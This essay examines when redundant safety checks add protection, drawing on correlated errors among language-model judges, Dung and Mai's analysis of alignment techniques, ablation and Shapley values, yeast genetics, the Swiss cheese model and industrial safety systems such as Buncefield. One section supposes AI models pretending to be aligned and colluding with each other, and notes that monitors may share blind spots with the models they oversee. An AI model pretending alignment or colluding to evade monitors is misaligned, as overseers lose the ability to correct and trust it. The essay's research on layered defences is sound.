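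In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

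Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of independent votes with the formula *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ), where *k* is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 count as about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6. A majority vote among the nine was right 72.0% of the time, almost exactly as often as the best single judge.

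That is a strong argument against using nine judges in a voting system, but it doesn't apply to an any-flag system, where one judge is enough to block. The best judge was wrong on 28% of items, and all nine were wrong on only 5%. If each wrong answer were a miss, the other eight judges would catch most of what the best judge missed, though they would probably add many false alarms too. An engineer would need to check how the system combines the judges' answers before removing seven of the nine on the basis of "two effective votes".

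Kohli also tested whether shared difficulty explained the correlation, measuring each item's difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed about it. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, or 13.5% with a finer division of the items. This suggests that the items that are hard for language models are often not the ones people disagree about, so a team can't find the models' shared weak spots by asking which cases look difficult to a person. The result doesn't contradict Eckhardt and Lee, who define difficulty by how many of the programs fail.

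Using different models may reduce shared errors only a little. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and varying the model family, prompt style or random starting point in training did not remove their shared errors. Error correlations were 0.36 to 0.39 between judges that differed only in that starting point, and averaged 0.24 between different models.

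Adding a check that works differently may help more than adding another of the same kind. In Yang's test, the misses of the two language-model judges had a correlation of roughly 0.4, while the correlation between a judge's misses and those of the fixed rules was about zero. This is one test with one set of rules, but the result fits Littlewood and Miller's model, since different cases are likely to be hard for rules and for language models. Pairing a text classifier with a probe of a model's internal activity is meant to reduce shared misses in a similar way.

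Most of these studies used exam questions or general judgements rather than attacks, and the models they tested are no longer the newest. If the trend that Kim, Goel and their colleagues found has continued, today's stronger models share more of their errors than those models did.

### Predicting shared failures without data

For some safety measures there are no failure data at all, because the failures in question would be catastrophic and have not happened. Dung and Mai tried to work out by argument which measures would fail together. They took seven techniques for alignment, which means making an AI system behave as people intend, and asked whether each would break down under seven conditions:

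- developers are unwilling to pay for the technique, in money or lost performance
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- a model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned
- AI systems collude with each other
- training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing one
- a model learns the wrong general lesson from its alignment training

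The three techniques that fit most easily into current practice are training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judged all three vulnerable to the same five conditions, and the last two to collusion as well. Using all three together would therefore protect much less than if they failed independently.

Two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, looked complementary. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Both techniques clearly failed under only one shared condition, when a model learned the wrong general lesson. Every other technique also failed under that condition except Scientist AI, a proposal to build systems that explain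 and predict but don't pursue goals.

This kind of analysis can show that two protections rely on the same assumption. That is enough to reject a calculation that multiplies their failure rates, and researchers can use it to choose which pairs to test first. It doesn't give values for *p*, *q* or ρ. Dung and Mai count a technique as vulnerable if there is a "non-negligible chance" that it fails under a condition, so one entry may stand for a 2% chance and another for a 90% chance. Two techniques that are both vulnerable to collusion might also fail in different instances of it.

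The entries are also open to dispute. One technique builds a stronger AI by having a person split tasks among weaker ones. Dung and Mai's table marks it as safe from deception, but their text says it may be prone to deception. They call the analysis exploratory, and it would be a poor basis for removing a working protection or declaring a pair of techniques safe.

### Tests that share a check's blind spot

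Correlation is often a good reason to remove a check. If B tends to miss the same cases as A, it catches little that A doesn't, and the money might be better spent on something different. But B can also appear to add little because the test set leaves out the kinds of cases A misses, and B may then be the most valuable check the team has.

In the version of the example where different requests are hard for A and B, the engineers who built A might also write the test. If they never thought of the kind of attack in the 10 requests that are hard for A, they would leave those requests out. On the remaining 90, A misses 1% and B misses 11%, and B makes less than one unique catch. The team would conclude that B is a worse check that adds almost nothing, but in use B would make 9.8 unique catches for every 100 harmful requests.

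In their reply to the critics, Knight and Leveson give a reason to expect testing to miss faults that programs share. If programmers are likely to make a certain mistake, the people who write the test data are likely to make it too. The reply cites Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together.

The problem is worse if A influenced the choice of test cases. Teams often collect harmful examples from cases their system has already flagged. If A flagged every case in the collection, A's miss rate on the test is zero, so B can't make a unique catch however good it is.

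Labels can cause the same error. When Kim and colleagues used one language model to grade the answers of others, it gave weaker models too much credit because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. If a team uses a language model that shares A's blind spot to label test requests as harmful or harmless, it will label the attacks that A misses as harmless. If B catches those attacks, its most useful catches will appear in the results as false alarms.

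A team can guard against this by looking for hazards that were found without either check, for example through customer complaints, incident investigations and attacks by outside testers. People who don't know which check flagged a request can also label the cases on which A and B disagree. These cases are usually few and include all of B's unique catches.

### Removing one check at a time

Even with a good test set, an ablation that removes one check at a time can mislead. Suppose a system has three checks and catches a harmful case if any of them flags it. In a test of 100 harmful cases, A and B catch the same 60, and C catches another 30. Removing C loses 30 catches, but removing either A or B alone loses none because the other still catches them. Removing both A and B would lose all 60.

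The three scores are therefore 0, 0 and 30, although the system catches 90 cases. Removing both checks that scored zero would miss 60 of those cases. Each score correctly measures the effect of removing one check, but only while the other two stay.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members, spreads the credit differently. A check's value is the average number of catches it adds across every possible order of adding the checks. Three checks can be added in six orders. A adds 60 catches in the three orders where it comes before B and none in the other three, so its average is 30. B's average is also 30, by the same reasoning. C adds 30 in every order, so its average is 30 too.

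| Check | Harms it catches | Lost if only this check goes | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 90 different harms | 30 | 90 |

The Shapley values add up to the 90 harms that the system catches, so they include the contribution that A and B make together. But they don't show which check to remove. All three checks have the same value, yet removing A loses no catches if B stays, while removing C loses 30. If the three cost the same to run, the team should consider dropping either A or B and should keep C.

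The team needs to know how many harms each combination of checks would catch. Ten checks have 1,024 combinations, far too many to try in service. But if the team has each check's separate verdict on every test case, it can compute the results for every combination from a single run, as long as no check changes another's input. Otherwise, it can at least test the 45 pairs, and it should repeat the ablation after each removal, because removing A raises B's score from 0 to 60.

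Removing B alone also measures its value only while A is working. If A is out of service 2% of the time and B isn't affected by the same outages, B catches an average of 1.2 of the 100 harms that A would otherwise have caught. That is far fewer than the 60 B would catch if A were always out of service, but an ablation run while A is working can't detect this contribution.

### Gene deletions in yeast

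Geneticists have done this kind of experiment on baker's yeast, building collections of strains that each lack one of its roughly 6,000 genes. In rich medium, a broth that supplies nearly everything yeast needs, about 80% of the genes can be deleted one at a time with no obvious effect on growth. Most of the genome therefore looks unnecessary when judged by single ablations in that one environment.

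Costanzo and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, built more than 23 million yeast double mutants, each with two altered genes, and compared their growth with the growth expected from the two single mutations. About 550,000 pairs grew worse than expected. In the extreme cases, called synthetic lethality, the yeast survives the loss of either gene but dies if it loses both. Those genes correspond to A and B in the three-check example.

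The same data offer some support for removing checks. Only about 2% of the pairs tested did worse than predicted, and another 350,000 or so did better. For the great majority of pairs, the single mutations were a good guide to the double one. A team with several checks that each score zero shouldn't assume that every pair is dangerous to remove, but it can't tell which pairs are without testing them or understanding what each check is for.

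Hillenmeyer and colleagues (2008), in *The Chemical Genomic Portrait of Yeast*, ran 1,144 tests on the yeast deletion collections under different drugs and other stresses. They found that 97% of the deletions measurably affected growth in at least one condition. Some of the genes that looked unnecessary in rich medium were needed only under a particular stress.

The yeast experiments show that deleting one gene at a time in a single favorable environment, such as rich medium, can badly underestimate what the gene does. Removing one safety check during a month of ordinary traffic, with every other check working, can mislead in the same way. The experiments don't show that 97% of safety checks are worth keeping. A measurable effect on growth may be small, and running so many tests makes some effect easier to find. Evolution also tends to eliminate genes that never help, while a company can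 keep running a useless check for years.

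## The Swiss cheese model and the case against extra layers

People who want to keep a redundant check often appeal to the Swiss cheese model, psychologist James Reason's account of how accidents happen. It depicts a system's defences as slices of cheese between a hazard and its possible victims. Every slice has holes, and the hazard causes harm only when the holes line up. An extra slice therefore seems to add protection with little downside, even if it has holes of its own. But some sociologists and political scientists argue that extra layers can make a system more dangerous.

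### Reason's model

Reason and John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, first sketched the picture on a paper napkin in a pub in 1987, as Larouzee and Le Coze (2020) recount in *Good and bad reasons*. Wreathall drew overlapping planes, and Reason added the holes. In the version Reason published in 1990, the planes stood for parts of an organisation, from senior decision-makers to technical defences. In the 1997 version, only the defences were still planes, and a triangle beneath them showed how management decisions and working conditions weaken them.

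In *Human error*, a short article for doctors, Reason (2000) gives two sources for the holes. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or system, such as slips and broken rules, and their effects usually pass quickly. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and others. They include understaffing, unworkable procedures and alarms that nobody trusts, and can lie dormant for years. Reason thought latent conditions were the better target because an organisation can find and fix them before an accident.

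The holes keep opening, closing and moving, which is another reason an ablation run while A is working well can undervalue B.

The model supports two claims that matter for removing a check: an accident in a well-defended system needs several failures, and a layer with holes can still be worth having. On the first claim, Hopkins (2023) writes in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* that each barrier's failure is necessary for the accident, but none is sufficient. Accident reports are therefore a biased record of B's performance, since they include only the cases in which B failed along with every other barrier.

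The Swiss cheese picture doesn't show that the layers fail independently, and Reason's own examples suggest that they often don't. Understaffing weakens every layer that depends on people. At Chernobyl, the same operators breached several layers by switching off one safety system after another.

The drawing also doesn't show that more layers are always better. In it, a slice can stop a hazard or let it through, but it can't create one or widen the holes in the next slice. Removing a slice therefore never helps, just as removing B from an any-flag pair never reduces misses if nothing else changes. The drawing also leaves out what each slice costs and how much gets past the others, so the sixth stool test would look as worthwhile as the first.

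### The critics and Reason's reply

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who co-ran the Knight and Leveson experiment, has called the model a new version of a 1930s theory that compared accidents to a row of falling dominoes. She also objected that the model assumes barriers are independent. Hopkins answers that a falling domino knocks over the next one, whereas in Reason's model, when one barrier fails, the next normally holds. He grants that real barriers are often not independent but doesn't consider this a fault of the model. He thinks major accidents happen because barriers people relied on were not in place, usually for organisational reasons, rather than by extraordinary coincidence.

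Hopkins is right about the dominoes, but Leveson's point about independence is still a good warning against using the Swiss cheese model to argue that five layers make an accident almost impossible. That argument assumes the layers fail independently, which the model doesn't show.

Readers also disagree about what the picture means. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 people, most of them in healthcare quality work, who said they knew the model well. Only 31% identified an active error as one of the holes. Asked how to make the system safer, 89% chose plugging a hole, 32% adding a slice and 7% removing a slice. Perneger scored the last answer as incompatible with the model. That follows from the picture, but a respondent who chose that answer after seeing an extra layer cause harm would have lost a mark. The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages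 may not hold for the whole profession.

Reason replied to critics in *Revisiting the "Swiss Cheese" Model of Accidents* (2006), a report with Erik Hollnagel and Jean Pariès. He conceded that no experiment could refute the model, but said he had never intended it as a scientific model of that kind. Larouzee and Le Coze defend it as a picture that people from different professions can share, and credit it with shifting attention from individual workers to the whole organisation. In 1997, though, Reason himself wrote that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes remote from the accident.

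This is a fair defence of the model as a guide for investigators. But a team can't use a model that no evidence could refute to decide whether B is worth keeping. *Hot cheese* proposes a less static model in which extra defences can cause hazards.

### How a safety device can cause an accident

The sociologist Charles Perrow made the general case against extra layers in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems, because their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and trouble spreads too fast for people to stop it. A safety device is one more part, so it adds possible interactions. Perrow drew on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who blamed added complexity for failures that disable several components at once. Hagen observed that engineers kept proposing extra components as the fix for such failures.

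The Fermi reactor in Michigan came close to disaster in this way in 1966. A piece of metal that its builders had installed as a safety device broke off and blocked the flow of coolant to part of the core, and some of the fuel melted.

Perrow's argument is a reason to look for harm from every added device, but it provides no estimate of how much to expect. A filter that reads a copy of each request and returns a verdict can cause harm in fewer ways than a metal plate in a reactor's coolant flow.

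After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In his 2004 paper *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure in three ways. Extra guards might introduce a failure that disables the whole force, lead the other guards to make less effort, or encourage people to take more risks.

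### Extra components that disable the others

Sagan explains the first route with aircraft engines, in a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces. An extra engine can keep a plane in the air if the others stop, but it can also explode or start a fire that destroys the plane. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures destroy the plane in this way. The table compares that assumption with 1%. Both cases use a 10% chance that each engine fails, which is far higher than for any real engine, and a plane that can fly on one engine.

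| Engines | Chance of a crash if 40% of failures are destructive | Chance of a crash if 1% are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 8.2% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 11.5% | 0.40% |
| 4 | 15.1% | 0.41% |

Removing the third engine makes the plane safer in the first case and three times as likely to crash in the second. Sagan reports that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for its 777.

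A traitor among guards is the equivalent of the engine fire, and a larger force is more likely to contain one. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies that a larger force is also better able to withstand one. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the remaining guards are in serious trouble, but with twenty guards the defection would make little difference. A larger force can also require two people to be present wherever one traitor could cause a catastrophe.

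The same calculation applies to safety checks. Suppose a fault in B sometimes disables A too, letting every harmful request through until someone repairs it. In the two-check example with independent failures, the fault would have to be present about 9% of the time, or nearly three days a month, before the pipeline would be safer without B. If A and B miss the same requests, B prevents nothing, so a fault of any duration makes B harmful overall.

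A count of changed decisions won't reveal this risk unless B breaks during the test. Better evidence would come from records of past outages, or from a trial in which engineers crash B in a copy of the system and see whether A keeps working. The team should also check what B can alter and whether the two checks share a server, a password or a settings file. If B endangers A, running B on a separate machine may remove the danger and keep the nine catches.

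### Checkers who rely on one another

Sagan's second route applies only to people and organisations, because it depends on their knowing about the redundancy. A guard who knows that others are on duty, for example, may make less effort. *Redundancy and Reliability* shows with a formal model that this drop in effort can make a system with more redundancy less reliable.

Suppose a human reviewer working alone would catch 90 of 100 harmful requests and miss 10. If two such reviewers each relax because of the other and catch only 60, together they miss 16, assuming they err independently. The pair does worse than the lone reviewer whenever each catches fewer than about 68.

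If B is an automatic filter, its catch rate doesn't fall because a reviewer is also checking. If it catches 90 out of 100 errors, the pair will miss no more than 10 even if the reviewer stops reading, which is no worse than a careful reviewer alone. A weak filter can do harm if it makes a good reviewer careless. If the filter catches 50 and the reviewer's own catches fall from 90 to 70, the pair misses 15, and the team would do better to remove the filter, provided that the reviewer then becomes careful again.

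Replaying the logs without the filter would overstate the number of misses here, because the reviewer gave the logged verdicts while relying on the filter. The replay would predict 30 misses, when the true number might be 10, and this error favours keeping the check. To avoid it, the team could run a seeded test in which some reviewers know that a filter is in place and others know that there is none.

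How much people relax matters a great deal, and Bunn complains that Sagan had no data on it. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn shows the effect of lowering it by 15% or 5% of its current level instead. The table gives the resulting chance that at least one guard is effective.

| Guards | Each added guard takes off 15 points | Takes off 15% | Takes off 5% |
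|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Cutting the guards from four to two helps under Sagan's assumption and hurts under both of the others. Bunn finds Sagan's version less plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't expect the guards' effectiveness to fall to zero. He also describes how adding guards could make each one more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and they might stand and fight if there were more of them.

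Bunn recommends settling the matter with the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage. These are imperfect for this purpose because the guards know when a test is happening and are less likely to slack during it.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates a country that keeps hiring guards until the public feels secure. When new guards could be infiltrators and the capacity to supervise them stayed fixed, security rose at first, then fell before reaching the desired level. Guards relying on each other wasted money and made the infiltration problem worse. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but its results follow from assumptions about guards that nobody had measured.

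### Double-checking medicines on children's wards

Hospitals provide better data. Many require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a child receives them. Westbrook and colleagues (2020) studied this practice in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

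The rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. The second nurse worked independently for only 36 of these (1%). For 3,296, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for instance by reading out the calculated dose. The other 231 had an incomplete check or none.

Where the rules required a double check, the odds of an error were 11% lower with one than without, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The study therefore found no clear benefit, though a useful one remains possible. Where the rules didn't require a double check, nurses chose to do one for 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses than for the rest.

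Neither comparison was randomized. Nurses may have skipped required checks when the dose was simple, which would hide a benefit, or when they were rushed, which would exaggerate one. Nurses who volunteered for extra checks may have been more careful in general.

The result is good evidence that a second check loses much of its value when the first checker supplies the answer. It supports removing the second check mainly to save nurses' time, because it doesn't show that double-checking made the nurses careless or caused errors. A hospital could instead make the checks independent, but 36 doses are far too few to show whether that would work.

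### Taking more risk because a backup exists

The third route is overcompensation, in which people respond to a safety measure by doing something more dangerous. Sagan's main example, also on Farnam Street, is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in January 1986. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber O-rings, the second meant to seal the joint if hot gas got past the first.

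The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, warned that cold weather might stop the first seal from working properly. Four senior Thiokol managers at first supported a delay. According to Sagan, they changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold made both seals less resilient, and both failed.

Others explain the decision differently. The official inquiry stressed pressure to launch on schedule, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan described an organisation whose rules had gradually come to allow more risk. Sagan's account explains why the managers found the second seal reassuring, but one launch isn't enough to tell which influence was decisive. Nor does his account show that the shuttle would have been safer with one seal. With only one, the managers might have delayed that launch, but on a warmer day a second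 seal might have held when the first leaked.

In the two-check example with independent failures, B reduces misses from 10 to 1, so people would have to expose the system to ten times as many harmful requests to cancel the benefit. If A and B miss the same requests, any increase in exposure leaves the system worse off than it would be without B. A check is therefore most likely to do harm in this way when people trust it and it fails along with the others, as the second seal did.

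A team can look for overcompensation by comparing how much risk people accepted before and after B was added, and by searching past decision records for cases where someone cited B as the reason to go ahead. Removing B makes the system safer only if people then become more cautious, and they may not. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, overcompensation didn't reduce security on its own, but it left the system more vulnerable to a shared failure.

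The extra activity may also be valuable enough to justify some added risk, as when a filter lets a company offer a useful service that would otherwise be too dangerous.

### Layered defence at AI companies

AI developers now describe their own safety measures in similar terms. OpenAI lists "defense in depth", meaning several protections against the same failure, as a core principle in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) appeals to the same idea in discussing misuse. For models that might pursue goals their developers didn't intend, it proposes two lines of defence. Training should make the model behave well, and monitoring and access controls should limit the damage if training fails.

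Dung and Mai cite both documents but report no estimate from either company of how often its layers would fail together. Without one, an outsider can't tell how much protection each extra layer adds. Dung and Mai also knew of no earlier study devoted to which AI safety techniques share weaknesses. The two lines of defence in DeepMind's paper at least differ in kind, though that would help less if the monitor were a language model trained much like the model it oversees.

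Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some techniques in reserve in case conditions change. A team that doubts the value of B could likewise take it out of service but keep it in working order. This would avoid B's delays and false alarms, but the team would still have to maintain and test it.

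## Safety-instrumented systems that are built to act rarely

For decades, chemical plants and refineries have maintained safeguards that rarely act. Many of these are safety-instrumented functions, in which a sensor measures something such as pressure, a logic unit checks whether the reading is dangerous, and a final element, usually a valve, puts the plant into a safe state.

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) cover the design and operation of this equipment. IEC 61508 deals with electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 adapts it to industries such as chemicals, oil refining and paper. A demand is an event that requires a safety function to respond. Under IEC 61511, a function that acts only on demand is in low-demand mode if demands come no more than once a year, as Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) explain in *Whitepaper on the topic of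 how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*.

A safety-instrumented function is designed to act rarely. *Functional safety* (2003), the Bureau of Indian Standards' word-for-word adoption of the first edition of IEC 61511, advises companies to make the process itself as safe as they can and to use protective systems for the remaining risk.

Engineers rate a low-demand function by its average probability of failure on demand, the chance that it won't work when needed. For a check, this is the share of hazards reaching it that it misses, or 1 − *c* in the notation of the two-check example. The standard sorts functions into four integrity levels. A level 1 function fails on between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 demands, and these limits are ten times lower at each higher level. The rating doesn't depend on how often the function has acted.

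### A layer-of-protection analysis

Engineers often use layer-of-protection analysis to decide whether a plant needs such a function. They multiply the frequency of a fault that could lead to an accident by the probability that each layer of protection fails, then compare the result with the highest accident frequency the company will tolerate. Chambers (2020), of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), traces the method to the 1990s in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*.

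Suppose a reactor's cooling fails once every ten years on average, and the vessel will burst if nothing stops the pressure from rising. An alarm first prompts an operator to act. The safety-instrumented function shuts off the feed at a higher pressure, and a relief valve opens at a higher pressure still.

| Event or layer | Chance that the layer fails | How often the hazard gets this far and continues |
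|---|---|---|
| Cooling fault | – | Once in 10 years |
| Alarm and operator | 1 in 10 | Once in 100 years |
| Safety-instrumented function | 1 in 100 | Once in 10,000 years |
| Relief valve | 1 in 100 | Once in 1 million years |

The plant needs the function about once a century, so there is an 82% chance that it will not act in 20 years. But without it, the accident frequency would rise from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 10,000 a year.

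If the company switched the function off for 20 years, it would probably have no accident. The chance of an accident in that time would be 0.2%, compared with 0.002% if the function stayed on. By the rule of three, the company would need about 30,000 plant-years without an accident while the function was off to show that the accident frequency was no higher than 1 in 10,000 a year.

The function's successes would also be hard to interpret. If it shut off the feed, the relief valve would probably have prevented an accident anyway, because the valve works 99 times out of 100.

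The analysis gives precise answers from inputs that are often rough, and it can leave out causes. Chambers typically finds three to five credible starting faults for a hazard, but has seen many analyses that consider only one. In one of his examples, staff at a fuel depot connect the wrong tank once in 200 transfers, which is 0.25 times a year at 50 transfers a year. If the reactor had a second fault of that frequency and the same three layers protected against it, the accident frequency would be 3.5 in a million a year with the function and 3.5 in 10,000 without it. An analysis that left out the second fault would understate how much removing the function increases the risk.

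### How the tolerable-risk target changes the answer

With only the cooling fault to consider, the decision depends on the accident frequency that the company will tolerate.

| Tolerable accident frequency | How often the function may fail on demand | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 a year | No function needed | Remove it |
| 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 time in 10 | Replace it with a cheaper one |
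| 1 in 1 million a year | 1 time in 100 | Keep it as it is |
| 1 in 10 million a year | 1 time in 1,000 | Improve it or add another layer |

Two companies could therefore agree on every fact about the reactor and reach opposite decisions. Chambers recommends a target low enough to meet British law's expectation that companies reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

A target can also conflict with a comparison of expected harm and cost. The function prevents about one accident every 10,000 years. If an accident would cost $100 million, the function prevents about $10,000 of expected harm a year. A company that spent $30,000 a year on it would save money on average by removing it, but a target of 1 in a million would require the company to keep it. That may still be reasonable, since a burst reactor could kill people or ruin the company.

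A faulty sensor can also trigger a false alarm that shuts down a healthy plant. If this happened once in ten years, there would be about ten false shutdowns for every real demand and 1,000 for every accident prevented. Engineers often reduce false shutdowns by installing three sensors and shutting down only if at least two agree, a compromise between acting when any sensor flags a problem and acting only when all of them do.

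### When a layer earns separate credit

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently of each other and of the original fault. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009), written by British regulators and industry specialists, gives three tests that a layer must pass before an analyst counts it:

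- It must be effective, which means that it can detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time, without help from another layer.
- It must be independent of the other layers and of the fault that starts the sequence.
- It must be auditable, so that the company can keep checking that it still performs as intended.

A high-level alarm with its own sensor isn't a complete layer, because a person or device must also stop the flow. If two layers share a sensor, a valve or an operator, the simplest form of the analysis counts them as one. The guidance also limits the credit for an alarm that runs through the ordinary control system to a tenfold reduction in risk, even if its owners think it is more reliable. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) includes access security and management of change in its list of core attributes, since a layer that anyone can switch off or alter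 may not work when it is needed.

Suppose the reactor's cooling fails because a pressure sensor sticks, and the alarm uses the same sensor. The alarm can't respond to this fault, so the plant needs the safety-instrumented function once a decade instead of once a century. The accident frequency is 1 in 100,000 a year with the function and 1 in 1,000 a year without it. Removing the alarm would make no difference to this fault, though the alarm might still help with others. Removing the function would increase the accident frequency by ten times as much as the original analysis suggested.

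### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Engineers often duplicate a function so that either of two channels can shut down the plant. If each channel fails 1 time in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But the two channels' sensors may come from the same faulty batch, or one technician may set both incorrectly.

The beta factor, β, is the share of a channel's failures that come from causes affecting both channels. If each channel has a probability *p* of failing, the chance that both fail is approximately

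β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The first term covers failures from a shared cause, and the second covers independent failures that happen to coincide. With *p* at 1% and β at 10%, the terms are 0.1% and 0.0081%, so the pair fails about 1 time in 900. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1 in the formula for correlated misses.

Shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of that figure, so another channel of the same kind would add very little. If the shared causes disabled all three channels, adding a third would reduce failures from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 1,000. A company that already had three channels could remove one with little loss of safety. Removing one of the remaining two would increase failures much more, to 1 in 100.

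β is hard to measure because both channels rarely fail together. If the plant needed the pair once a century, both would fail on demand about once in 90,000 years. Companies can pool test results from many plants, but analysts usually also rely on judgement about how much the channels differ in design, location and maintenance. If β were 5% instead of 10%, the pair would fail on about 1 in 1,700 demands instead of about 1 in 900.

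### Proof testing

A safety function that never acts may be working or broken. Some faults shut down the plant or trigger an automatic diagnostic, but others stay hidden until the function is needed or tested. Companies run proof tests to look for these hidden faults. IEC 61511 requires them to test the whole function, including the sensor, the logic and the valve, and to base the interval on the calculated probability of failure.

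If a safety function develops hidden faults at a rate λ and is tested at intervals of τ, it is broken about λτ/2 of the time on average, provided that this fraction is small. The formula assumes that each test finds every fault and that repairs are quick.

With 0.02 hidden faults a year and yearly tests, the function is unavailable about 1% of the time. Without any tests for 20 years, it would be unavailable about 18% of the time on average, with a 33% chance of being broken at the end. In the reactor example, the average accident frequency would rise from 1 in a million a year to about 18 in a million, even though nobody had removed the function. There would probably still be no accidents on record.

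Proof tests don't find every hidden fault. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* gives several reasons. Testing a canister of explosion-suppressing powder would destroy it, and some tests would expose workers to dangerous pressure or toxic materials. A poor test can also miss a dead channel in a redundant pair if the other channel still closes the valve. If yearly tests found only 90% of hidden faults, the other 10% would accumulate, and the function's average unavailability over 20 years would be nearly 3% instead of 1%.

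The timing of tests matters too. If a company tests both channels of a pair on the same day each year, both are most likely to be broken just before the next test. Even without shared causes of failure, a pair with 0.02 hidden faults per channel a year would fail about 1 time in 7,500, rather than 1 in 10,000. Testing the channels six months apart would reduce that to about 1 in 12,000.

Lundteigen and colleagues give the example of a valve that must open to release gas from a vessel, with a mechanical device as backup. At two demands a year and a tolerable accident frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, the valve function needs about 3.6 tests a year. A target ten times stricter would require about 36, which they consider unrealistic and likely to wear out the equipment. They suggest that companies also count successful responses to real demands as tests. That would help with a function that acts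 several times a year, but not with one that acts once a century.

### The Buncefield explosion

The Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, exploded in December 2005 after two safeguards on one tank failed together. *Buncefield* (2011) is the official account by the Competent Authority, through which HSE and the Environment Agency jointly regulate such sites.

Tank 912 had a gauge that showed staff the fuel level and triggered three alarms. It also had an independent switch meant to stop the flow automatically if the level rose too high. On the night of the accident, the gauge stuck while the tank was filling with petrol. The level on the screen stopped rising, so none of the alarms sounded. The switch didn't work either, and more than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped before the vapour exploded. More than 40 people were injured, though nobody died, and the fire burned for five days.

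Staff had tested the switch periodically, but it could pass the test and be left disabled. Raising a lever on the switch simulated a full tank and set off the alarm. Lowering the lever disabled the switch, and only a padlock would keep the lever in its working position after the test. The contractor that installed the switch apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and didn't fit it. The manufacturer later added a pin that stopped the lever from moving into the disabled position.

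All three alarms depended on the gauge, so an analyst following the rules for independence would not have credited any of them as a layer of protection against a stuck gauge. The Competent Authority also found that the site depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often out of action. Managers never examined the two weaknesses together.

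The depot had already run without these switches. In 2004 it kept using Tank 912 for about three months after staff knew that an earlier switch had failed, and another busy petrol tank went without one for at least nine months. The Competent Authority mentions no overflow during those periods. The lack of a reported overflow is weak evidence that the switches were unnecessary, because a switch mattered only if the level rose too high and nobody stopped the flow.

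The gauge's record was more informative. It stuck 14 times in the 15 weeks before the explosion, about once a week. According to Chambers, analysts may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than about once in 11 years. Most of the gauge's failures did not lead to an overflow, but an analyst who assumed a rate close to that limit would have badly underestimated how much the tank depended on its switch.

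### Comparing actual demands with assumed ones

IEC 61511 requires companies to keep records of demands and equipment failures, and to investigate when a system doesn't behave as expected. The second edition also requires them to review whether the assumptions in their risk analysis still hold, but it remains unclear how often they should do this (Derbyshire, 2016, *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2*).

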